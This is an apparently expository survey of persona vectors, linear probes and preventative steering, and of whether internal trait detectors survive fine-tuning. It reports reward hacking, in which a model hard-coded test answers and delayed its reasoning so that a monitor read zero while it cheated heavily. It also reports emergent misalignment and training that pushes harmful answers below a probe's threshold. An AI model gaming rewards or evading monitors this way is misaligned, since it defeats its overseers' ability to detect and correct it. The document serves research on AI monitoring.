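# Steering or Editing a Model's Internal Features During Fine-Tuning, and Whether Those Features Can Still Detect the Trait Afterwards

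## Directions inside a language model and how they are found, read and changed

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has found that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of a language model's internal states. These concepts include properties of a text, such as whether a statement is true, and character traits, such as malice, sycophancy or a readiness to make things up. Researchers who have found a trait's direction can measure how far the model's state lies along it to estimate whether the trait is active. They can also push the state along the direction to change how strongly the trait shows in what the model writes. Developers have begun to apply that push during training to keep bad traits out of a model, and they would like to keep using the measurement afterwards. Whether the measurement still works then is a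 recent question, and few experiments have tested it.

### Activations, layers and fine-tuning

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28; both are small open models that recur in this research. At each layer, the model computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. This vector is called the activation, and papers usually write it as h.

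Each layer changes the activation by adding vectors to it. The layer's attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, its feed-forward block works on one token at a time, and each block adds its output vector to a running total called the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the residual stream at a given layer as the token's input embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all the blocks up to and including that layer. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add another vector at any layer, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

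A model's layers multiply activations by numbers called weights, which are set during training. A loss function measures how badly the model predicted the training text. The gradient is how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and the training algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the activation, ∂L/∂h, and the negative of this gradient is the direction in which shifting the activation would lower the loss fastest. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compares this negative gradient with a trait direction. When the two point the same way, more of the trait would lower the loss on the training data.

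Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Many experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze each original weight matrix W and learn two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, the adapter has about 524,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. Grant and colleagues fine-tune this way, at rank 64, on every linear module of the network. The adapters change the model's activations, so a direction measured before fine-tuning may no longer match the fine-tuned model.

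### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is the difference of means, v = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation on examples with the concept and μ₀ is the average on examples without it.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated this for character traits. The procedure starts from the name of a trait and a description of it in ordinary language, and yields a persona vector, a difference of means between responses that show the trait and responses that don't. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, give a full run of the recipe, for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B:

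1. They described the trait: responses that put other people's benefit first, often at a cost to the speaker.
2. A second language model wrote 50 moral dilemmas. Sun and Zhang put five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions in front of each, which makes 500 prompts.
3. A judge model rated every response from 0 to 100 for altruism. They kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50.
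4. They ran the surviving responses through Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, separately at every layer.
5. They subtracted the non-altruistic activations from the altruistic ones and averaged the differences, which gives one vector per layer, and went on to use the vector from layer 20.

The recipe scales well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a version of it to 240 traits. The recipe leaves some choices open, such as which tokens to average. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes one vector from the prompt tokens, one from the last prompt token alone and one from the response tokens, and uses the response-token vector in its experiments. A more basic weakness is that the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets. If the malicious responses are also shorter and ruder than the others, the "evil" vector partly represents shortness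 and rudeness. Varied questions and a strict judge help. Anthropic also checked its vectors by adding them to the model's activations and confirming that the trait appeared.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation h plus a constant. Fitting, usually by logistic regression, adjusts w and b until the result is high for examples with the concept and low for the rest. The weight vector w is also a direction, but unlike the difference of means, it depends on how the activations scatter within each class. This dependence is explicit in Fisher's discriminant, a related classifier with a closed-form solution, where w is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes.

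Both methods need labeled examples, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few at a time. Researchers then inspect which texts activate each dictionary entry, or latent. Each latent has two directions. The encoder's vector determines how active the latent is on a given h, and the decoder's vector is what the latent contributes to the rebuilt activation.

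### Reading, steering and ablating

Let v be a direction of length 1. Three operations on an activation h cover most of what researchers do with it:

- The readout is the projection h·v, a single number: how far h lies along v.
- Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from the concept.
- Directional ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which removes whatever part of h lies along v.

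In a model whose activations have two coordinates, the direction might be v = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation h = (2, 1). The readout is then 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 3 adds 3v = (1.8, 2.4) to h and gives (3.8, 3.4), whose readout is 5. Ablation subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6) from h and gives (0.8, −0.6), whose readout is 0.

A second activation, (1, 3), has a readout of 3. Steering with the same α raises the readout to 6, so the gap between the two activations' readouts stays the same. Ablation changes the second activation to (−0.8, 0.6), with a readout of 0, so the two activations now have the same projection onto v. They are still different vectors, and projecting them onto a different direction separates them easily.

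Real persona vectors don't have length 1, and papers set α in different units, so steering coefficients from different papers can't be compared directly. Grant and colleagues add twice the raw persona vector at layer 20, at every token. Sadeghi and Becker scale the push to the length of the activation. This scaling is needed because, at the layers they study, that length is about 10 in a Llama model and about 40,000 in a Gemma model. A push that would badly disrupt the Llama model would have no noticeable effect on the Gemma model.

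Sun and Zhang used one altruism vector both to measure altruism and to steer the model. Measurement worked about as hoped, with prompts that urged altruism raising both the judge's ratings and the projection onto the vector. Steering changed the model's decisions as well as its wording. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give away, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a coefficient of 3. Negative steering had a weaker and erratic effect, and gifts went up again beyond a coefficient of −2. Responses lost coherence at large coefficients in either direction. Sun and Zhang suspect that selfishness may not simply be altruism with the sign reversed, in which case a single vector can't fully control both.

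### Scoring a detector

A readout is a number, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a response counts as showing the trait. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. In an experiment on questions a model can't answer, Sadeghi and Becker flagged a question if its score exceeded the 90th percentile of scores on questions the model got right, which means accepting a false alarm on about one answerable question in ten.

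Researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random example with the trait has a higher readout than a random example without it. Suppose three responses with the trait have readouts of 5, 4 and 2, and three without it have readouts of 3, 1 and 0. The response with the trait has the higher readout in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that examples without the trait tend to have higher readouts.

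AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 3 to all six readouts leaves it at 0.89, but a threshold of 2.5, which used to flag three of the responses, now flags all six. So a detector can keep a good AUROC after a change that makes its old threshold useless.

### Detecting along a direction and changing a concept along it

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction along which the concept varies, usually because of correlated noise. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose also that something unrelated, such as the text's topic, adds the same amount, either 2 or −2, to both coordinates. Activations without the concept are then (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and activations with it are (3, 2) and (−1, −2).

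The class means are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly how the concept changes the activation. This direction is a mediocre detector, with readouts of 2 and −2 without the concept, 3 and −1 with it, and an AUROC of 0.75. The direction (1, −1) has an AUROC of 1, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and leaves readouts of 0 and 0 without the concept and 1 and 1 with it. A good probe will use that direction, even though half of its weight is on the second coordinate, which carries no information about the concept by itself.

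The ranking of the two directions reverses when they are used to change the model, where (1, 0) works better than (1, −1). Adding (1, 0) to (2, 2) gives (3, 2), the activation the model would have had with the concept present. Adding (1, −1) gives (3, 1), which the model never produces on its own. This raises the probe's score to 2, higher than on any real example, but brings the activation no closer to (3, 2). Ablating (1, 0) also works better. Removing the component along it makes the two classes coincide, whereas after removing the component along (1, −1), their means still differ and a new linear readout separates them with an AUROC of 0.75.

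Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, worked out this distinction for brain recordings, where analysts were tempted to treat a decoder's weights as a map of where the brain handles a task. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply it to language and vision models. They call the direction along which the activation moves with the concept the pattern, and the direction that best predicts the concept the filter. Under their assumptions, the difference of means recovers the pattern, and the filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the pattern, where Σ is the covariance of all the activations. They also prove that, among directions of length 1, the difference of means maximizes the product of the readout's squared correlation with the concept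 and the variance of the activations along the direction. A least-squares probe maximizes only the correlation, so it may well yield a direction along which the activations hardly vary. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder's vector acts as a filter and the decoder's as a pattern, so Fel and colleagues recommend the encoder for detection and the decoder for specifying what training should change.

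Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters in practice. They built a continuous range of directions from a probe-like discriminant to the difference of means, and tested each as a detector and as a steering vector in three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they fixed how much each push could disturb the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction in between steered 27 to 56 percent better, although that gain shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering used the same texts. Still, in 59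 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for detection.

These results cover a handful of concepts in fairly small models, and the probe direction at one end of the family is computed from a formula, whereas most probes in use are trained with logistic regression. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a smaller study, reports a similar result. None of its seven attempts to steer a model toward correct answers raised the success rate consistently, including one along the weights of a probe for correctness. Steering along the difference of means did no better, so the choice of direction can't fully explain the failures. A probe can rely on anything that correlates with its labels, including things that have no influence on what the model does.

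Persona vectors are differences of means, which makes them a sensible choice for steering a model but possibly a weaker one for detecting a trait. Anthropic proposes them for both. The same vector that monitors a model for malice is also used in preventative steering, in which the developer adds it to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that the weights do not learn the trait. Other methods ablate a direction during training, penalize the model for relying on it, or use concept erasure, which transforms the activations until no linear probe can recover the concept. If the readout is low after such training, the trait may be gone, or it may persist in activations that have shifted so that the old vector misses it. The readout alone can't distinguish these cases, because training with the vector may also have made it a worse detector.

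## What it means for a detector to keep working after training

"The trait is still monitorable" can mean that the old persona vector still detects the trait in the fine-tuned model, that someone could fit a new vector that does, or only that a reader could notice the trait in the model's output. A developer who leaves the old detector running depends on the first meaning being true. An experiment that supports only the third gives no reason to trust a detector that reads the model's internal features.

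### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues sort these claims into five levels by how much of the original detector must change before the concept can be read again.

| Level | What may change | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original linear detector | Nothing | The old direction still separates examples with the concept from examples without it | Whether the old threshold still suits the scores |
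| 2. Refitted linear detector | The direction | A linear probe can still read the concept at the same layer | Whether the old detector had failed unnoticed |
| 3. Refitted nonlinear detector | The direction and the type of probe | The layer still holds information about the concept | Whether the model uses that information |
| 4. Another layer | The layer as well | The information is somewhere in the model | What happened at the original layer |
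| 5. Another model | Everything | The concept is recognizable in the text | What the trained model's own activations contain |

Which detectors still work after training helps to diagnose what training did. If the original detector fails but a refitted linear one succeeds, the concept has moved to a new direction, which is called re-encoding. Refitting requires labeled examples, and a probe with several thousand adjustable weights can fit noise, so its score is meaningful only on examples that weren't used to fit it.

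If every linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the layer encodes the concept nonlinearly. Suppose activations with the concept are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and activations without it are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), and no linear readout has an AUROC above 0.5. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, so a probe that can compute this product separates the classes perfectly. A later layer can perform the same multiplication and make the concept linearly readable again, which is one reason to test other layers.

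A flexible probe may also compute a concept from information that the model itself never combines, so its score should be compared with the same probe's score on a model trained without the intervention. Fel and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC in experiments on harmful answers. The gain was similar in runs with no penalty on harm, so they saw little sign that the concept had become nonlinear.

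Failure at the first three levels doesn't prove that the concept is gone. Fel and colleagues note that a model might spread the concept over several layers or token positions, or store it in more complicated interactions than their probes can read. Success also doesn't show that the model behaves badly. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests has to recognize harm, so a harmfulness probe should work well on it.

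### The trait and the readout can fall separately

Whether an intervention removed the trait and whether the detector reports this correctly are separate questions, which gives four cases:

| | Readout fell | Readout stayed high |
|---|---|---|
| **Trait fell** | Correct: the intervention worked | False alarm |
| **Trait persisted** | Missed detection | Correct: the intervention failed |

To tell a success from a missed detection, the developer has to measure behavior with a method the intervention did not act on, such as a judge model's ratings of new responses or tests not used in training.

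In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) produced both cases with the same readout. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The reward depended on passing one visible test, so the model could cheat by writing a program that just returned its expected answer. Hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, showed whether the program solved the problem.

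Zhou and Tao added a penalty for settling on an answer early, since a cheating program needs no reasoning. To compute it, they cut the model's written reasoning short, made it answer from there, and counted how often this answer matched its final one. One version combined five cut points, and the other used a single cut after the first quarter. They trained each version three times with different random seeds. At the end of all six runs, the median score was exactly zero. The model cheated on 9 to 16 percent of its outputs in three of the runs and on 88 to 94 percent in the other three.

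The mean score was no more informative. With the single cut, the run that cheated on 93 percent of outputs had a lower mean than the two runs that cheated on 9 and 13 percent. In the runs that cheated heavily, the model had learned to open with general remarks about reading the tests or making a plan, so the cheating answer came after the cut.

Three seeds in one environment can show that the same readout can occur with either outcome, but not how often this happens. The penalty also made a low score easy to get, because it applied only to outputs that settled earlier than the average for the same problem, and the model could avoid it by settling later. These scores come from the model's text, and the result doesn't carry over directly to a persona vector, but the same ambiguity exists for any score that training pushes down.

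Zhou and Tao also trained against a linear probe on activations. This probe failed because it had never worked at the position where the training software applied it, not because training had taught the model to evade it. Before training, the probe had separated cheating from honest programs with an AUROC of 0.775 when it read the last token of the code. During training, the software applied it after an added exchange that asks the model whether it responded truthfully and fills in "Yes". At that position the score was about one billionth from the first recorded step, so a plot of the scores would have looked like complete success, even though all three runs ended with at least 95 percent cheating.

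A fall in both the trait and the readout is only weak evidence that the detector still works, because a detector stuck at zero would give the same reading. Establishing that it works also requires evidence that it gives high scores to examples that have the trait.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks examples. A deployed detector also needs to stay calibrated, meaning that its scores keep the same relation to the threshold after training. In the ten invented scores below, training lowers every score by 4, and the threshold stays at 5.5.

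| | Scores with the trait | Scores without it | AUROC | Flagged above 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.96 | Four of the five true cases |
| After training | 5, 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 0.96 | None |

In both rows, the example with the trait has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs. A paper that reported only AUROC would therefore show no damage, although in use the detector would now miss every example with the trait. Anyone who knows about the shift can fix this by setting the threshold to 1.5, which flags the same four cases as before. If training had lowered only the scores with the trait, the two groups would overlap more, and moving the threshold could not restore the old performance.

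A similar shift occurred in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), where fine-tuning directly lowered a probe's harmfulness score. The average score fell for both harmful and harmless answers until the harmful ones crossed the probe's fixed boundary and it flagged none of them, although the two groups were still separable. This kind of training may cause more than a calibration problem, since the original probe's AUROC also fell when Fel and colleagues ran it themselves.

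Calibration can also fail when nobody trains against the detector. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a detector for emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They ran 115 neutral prompts through each saved checkpoint and averaged the activations at the last prompt token. They then measured how far this average had moved along seven directions computed before fine-tuning, for traits including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A regression fitted on earlier training runs turned the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the detector flagged any checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6 percent.

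On LoRA runs with unseen datasets, this detector had an AUROC of 0.989 and missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues then applied it unchanged to full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the detector missed about 21.5 percent of the dangerous checkpoints. The activations had moved gradually over about 60 training steps under LoRA, but under full fine-tuning they moved nearly their full distance within ten steps, and the old threshold did not fit this faster path.

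### Testing on old text and on new outputs

To test whether a detector still works after training, Fel and colleagues use a fixed set of answers that existed before the intervention, including 1,000 labeled as harmful or safe. They run these answers through the trained model and apply the detector to the resulting activations. The labels remain valid because the text is the same, and there are plenty of harmful examples even if the trained model would no longer write any. Any change in AUROC must then come from a change in how the model represents the text.

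A model may be in a different internal state when it reads someone else's malicious answer than when it writes its own, and this design can miss that difference. A detector could pass because it recognizes malicious text, yet fail when the trained model shows malice in a subtler form that the old texts don't contain.

Scoring the model's own new outputs is closer to how a deployed detector works, and it can reveal such new forms. But someone has to label those outputs, and the text changes along with the activations, so a lower score may reflect milder responses or a worse detector. A successful intervention also leaves few examples of the trait, and AUROC can't be computed without any. Zhou and Tao had the opposite problem in the run they trained without any monitor. None of its 128 final outputs was an honest solution that passed every test, so there was nothing to compare the cheating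 outputs with.

Experimenters can get more examples by instructing the trained model to display the trait, but instructed behavior may differ from behavior that training produced. Zhou and Tao cite research in which monitors trained on prompted cheating could miss cheating that arose during reinforcement learning. It is best to test a detector on both old text and the trained model's new outputs. If it works on the old text but fails on the new outputs, the model still represents the old examples much as before, and the problem lies in how the model now expresses the trait.

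### How far detectors drift without any intervention

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations even if nobody intervenes on a trait direction. Suppose a detector's AUROC falls by 0.05 after fine-tuning with preventative steering. Steering accounts for the whole loss if the same fine-tuning without steering leaves AUROC unchanged, but for only 0.01 of it if AUROC would have fallen by 0.04 anyway. Measuring the effect of steering therefore requires a control run with the same data and training settings but no intervention.

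*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) shows why the control is needed. It studies methods that adapt a model by placing learned vectors ahead of its input. Probes transferred worse after the adaptation, but padding of the same length caused a similar drop, so the drop was not evidence of any effect specific to the adaptation.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest measurement of ordinary drift. Duan fitted linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect four properties of a prompt: harmful content, high stakes, personal data, and whether a request is really unsafe or only sounds so. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the models, which gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample. The updates were quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, LoRA fine-tuning,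 and QLoRA, which trains the LoRA adapters on top of a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share losing at least 0.05 | Share ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Fine-tuning typically weakened the probes only modestly, but about one in seven became unusable by Duan's standard, an AUROC below 0.70. AUROC also understates the practical damage. Across all updates, the probe for harmful content lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but at a threshold that allows one false alarm per hundred harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by 10 percentage points.

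The losses depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all updates, the personal-data probe lost at least 0.05 in 57 percent of combinations, against 8 percent for the probe that tells unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes. Part of this gap arose because the personal-data probe started from an AUROC of only 0.85 and some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data from text. But another adapter trained refusal and safety behavior, and the probe for unsafe requests still worked fairly well afterwards, so training a behavior doesn't automatically ruin the detector most closely related to it.

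Most of the lost information was recoverable, since refitted probes regained a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC in a sample of 42 combinations. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 combinations that needed it, although a repair only had to regain half of the loss or bring the AUROC above 0.70. Since w·(Ah) + b equals (Aᵀw)·h + b, the repaired detector is a new linear probe with weights Aᵀw, so this is a success at the second level. The repair is risky for a character trait because, if fine-tuning has made the model less malicious, mapping its activations back to the old ones may also restore the old malice score.

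In his main experiments, Duan probes the last token of the prompt, while persona vectors usually come from response tokens. In a check on 12 combinations, probes on responses lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. The sample is small, but it suggests that persona vectors may drift more than his main results indicate.

Some fine-tuning does not visibly harm a detector. In the harmfulness experiments of Fel and colleagues, the original probe kept its AUROC of 0.87 through training without a harm penalty, so the drops in detection they found under other objectives are hard to attribute to fine-tuning in general. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes fitted on a base model can still work after the model has learned from another model's outputs. It also cites earlier work in which base-model probes often transferred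 to instruction-tuned versions. Ordinary drift varies too much between setups for one experiment to rely on another's control.

Measuring how far a concept's direction has rotated is a poor substitute for testing the detector. In one run by Fel and colleagues, the difference of means for harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees while the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84. If the difference between the two class means turns by 50 degrees and keeps its length, its component along the old direction is still 64 percent of that length (the cosine of 50 degrees). This may be enough to separate the classes if the noise is small.

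Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with steering in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They extracted persona vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy at successive points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. The earliest vectors, from 0.22 percent of the way through, had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. This is a weak but real resemblance, since random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine near 0. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, but they didn't test whether those vectors could also detect the traits in it.

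Persona vectors are useful as detectors only if they can distinguish harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning, which can also move a model's activations a long way. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same prompts. The harmless runs produced at most 0.5 percent misaligned answers, against 7 to 26 percent in the dangerous runs. Yet for Llama and Qwen, the harmless runs moved the activations 72 and 65 percent as far as the dangerous runs did in the space of the seven traits. In their main test, on other datasets, a detector based on a single "evil" persona vector missed 3.7 percent of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5 percent of the safe ones. The detector that used all seven traits flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. A rise along one persona vector during fine-tuning is therefore weak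 evidence that the model has become malicious.

Fine-tuning can change sparse-autoencoder latents far more than the activations they come from. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four ordinary tasks and compared each resulting model with the original on the same texts. The cosine similarity between old and new activations was at least 0.96. The latents of an autoencoder trained on the original model changed much more, especially in late layers. At layer 22, after 2,000 examples of a logical-inference task, the cosine similarity between old and new latents was 0.56.

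A cosine of 0.96 still allows a perpendicular change 28 percent as long as the activation itself. A latent in these autoencoders is exactly zero until its input passes a threshold, so a small change in the activation can switch it on or off. A detector that depends on whether one latent is active may therefore fail after fine-tuning that barely changes the activation's projection onto a fixed direction. Chopra measured how similar the latents stayed but did not test them as detectors, so how often this happens is unknown.

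## How preventative steering keeps a trait from being learned

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* proposed preventative steering for fine-tuning data that would also teach a model unwanted traits. Training on wrong answers to math problems, for example, can make a model malicious, sycophantic and prone to making things up.

### The method and its first results

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the trait's persona vector v from the original model and freeze it.
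2. In every forward pass of fine-tuning, replace the activation h at a chosen layer with h + εv, where ε is the steering strength.
3. Compute the loss on the steered model's predictions and update the weights as usual.
4. After training, remove v, so that the model runs on its new weights alone.

Anthropic tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets built to induce malice ("evil"), sycophancy or hallucination (making up information). It compared this with fine-tuning normally and then subtracting the persona vector whenever the finished model generates text. Subtraction reduced the traits but also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Preventative steering limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

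In follow-up experiments, the same group taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. The facts were true, but training a model to state unfamiliar facts can make it more likely to make things up. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 percent and made the model hallucinate more. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, but at the strength needed to do so, accuracy on the new facts was 79 percent with preventative steering and 37 percent with subtraction after training.

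They also steered during training on harmless data, either correct medical answers or answers the model had written itself. MMLU scores hardly changed. The evil score stayed near zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. The model's own answers contain almost nothing new for it to learn, so preventative steering must also change the weights in a way that works against the trait, in addition to blocking what the model would learn from the data.

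### The "explaining away" account

Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. Its explanation is that if the added vector already makes the model malicious enough to predict malicious text, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction, an effect researchers call explaining the trait away.

A one-dimensional example shows what the account predicts. Suppose the model needs a readout of 3 along v, a vector of length 1, to predict the training text well. Its own readout, s, starts at 0, and steering adds εv. Let the loss be ½(s + ε − 3)². Without steering, training raises s to 3. With ε = 2, training raises s only to 1, which is the readout that remains after the developer removes the vector. With ε = 5, steering alone pushes the readout above 3, so training lowers s to −2. A model that started at s = 3 would end at the same values.

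Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more general version for preference training, where a model learns to produce responses that earn a higher reward. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its original distribution π₀. The best solution for a response y to a prompt x is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

where r is the reward. If the reward is a sum of terms log cᵢ, each measuring how strongly the response shows one concept, then log π* equals log π₀ plus (1/β) Σ log cᵢ and a constant. Suppose steering toward an unwanted concept u already adds λ log c_u to the model's log-probabilities. To reach the same target, the weights have to supply only (1/β − λ) log c_u. This vanishes when λ = 1/β, and for a larger λ the weights have to work against the concept.

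The derivation assumes the concepts are statistically independent, and it describes the best solution, not how training gets there. To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B with traits such as formality and overconfidence. Steering during training substantially reduced the poisoned traits, although by different amounts. Rewriting the reward and prompting for the trait also reduced them, so the reduction doesn't show that steering works through the proposed mechanism.

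### What steering does to the gradient and the loss

Grant and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers. One answer, to a question about helping people become more open to other perspectives, recommends manipulating and isolating them. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned models' responses for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 91.7 without a defense, 63.3 with ε = 1, 33.3 with ε = 2 and 2.8 with ε = 9.

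Steering with a random vector of the same length left the score at 98 percent of its undefended level, and steering with a sycophancy vector left it at 95 percent. This is evidence against the explanation that the model learns malice that appears only when something unusual is present in its activations, because any vector should then protect it.

The cosine between the negative gradient, −∂L/∂h, and the evil vector is positive when training pushes the model toward the trait. Before training, its average over the tokens of 200 training texts was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with steering at ε = 2, so adding the vector reversed the push. These cosines are small, but the average along a random direction was near zero. Adding a random vector also makes training push against that vector, but it doesn't reverse the push toward evil.

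Training changes weights, so a gradient on the activations only indirectly predicts how the activations will change. To check the prediction, the researchers took a single training step on each of 100 texts separately, then measured the change in activations with the steering vector removed. For every text, the change at layer 20 pointed less toward evil when the step used steering than when it didn't.

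The simplest form of the explaining-away account also predicts that steering lowers the loss on malicious text. How the loss depends on ε follows from the chain rule. Write h̃ₜ = hₜ + εv for the steered activation at token t. The strength ε affects the loss only through these activations, and each changes by v per unit of ε, so

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂h̃ₜ) · v.

The slope of the loss is therefore the sum of the gradient's projections onto v. While this sum is negative, slightly increasing either the trait or the steering lowers the loss. The loss reaches a local minimum where the sum crosses zero. Beyond that point, stronger steering raises the loss and training pushes against the trait. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is s + ε − 3, which changes sign at ε = 3 when s is 0.

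The measurements fit this pattern. The average loss per token was 3.703 without steering and lowest at ε = 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The loss minimum and the sign change need not coincide exactly, because the derivative adds up raw projections, while the cosine ignores how large the gradient is at each token. At ε = 2 the loss was 3.968, higher than without steering, yet the vector prevented most of the trait, and higher strengths prevented more of it.

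So preventative steering doesn't need to make the training text easier to predict. A higher loss doesn't protect the model by itself either, since a random vector raised the loss almost as much, to 3.938. The protection seems to depend on supplying too much of the targeted trait, which the weights then learn to offset.

This would also explain why steering can remove a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues further trained a model that had already learned to be malicious, using the same data. With ε = 2, its evil score ended 61.0 points lower than after the same training without steering, and with ε = 9, 88.4 points lower. Each reduction was within 2.8 points of the reduction from steering a fresh model at the same strength. As in the one-dimensional example, the final level depended on the steering strength and hardly at all on the starting point.

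The pressure against the trait fades as the weights adapt. During training at ε = 2, the cosine rose from −0.0226 to −0.0040 when measured with the vector present, and from 0.0122 to 0.0308 when measured on the same weights without it. Malicious data would therefore still push the finished model toward the trait, so a developer who fine-tunes the model again on similar data can't count on the earlier steering to protect it.

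### How much of the defense the gradient explains

To test whether the reversed gradient causes the defense or only accompanies it, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient directly, without applying a steering vector. At every layer and token, they either forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to oppose the trait, forced it to favor the trait, or removed it.

Forcing this component against the trait for one pass through the malicious data lowered the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it toward the trait on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, although the responses became much less coherent. The same changes along a random direction had little effect. The component's sign can therefore determine whether the model learns the trait.

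Without a defense, removing the gradient's component along the evil vector barely changed the model's score, which still reached 89.6. With preventative steering, removing it raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, leaving more than half of the protection in place. The rest of the protection must come from other changes that steering makes to the gradient. The component along the evil vector makes up less than 8 percent of the total squared change that steering causes in the gradient at layer 20.

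Two things could explain why removing the component along v didn't stop the model from learning malice. The weights that produce one coordinate of an activation also affect others, so an update driven by the rest of the gradient can still move the activation along v. The model may also learn malice partly through features that the persona vector doesn't capture.

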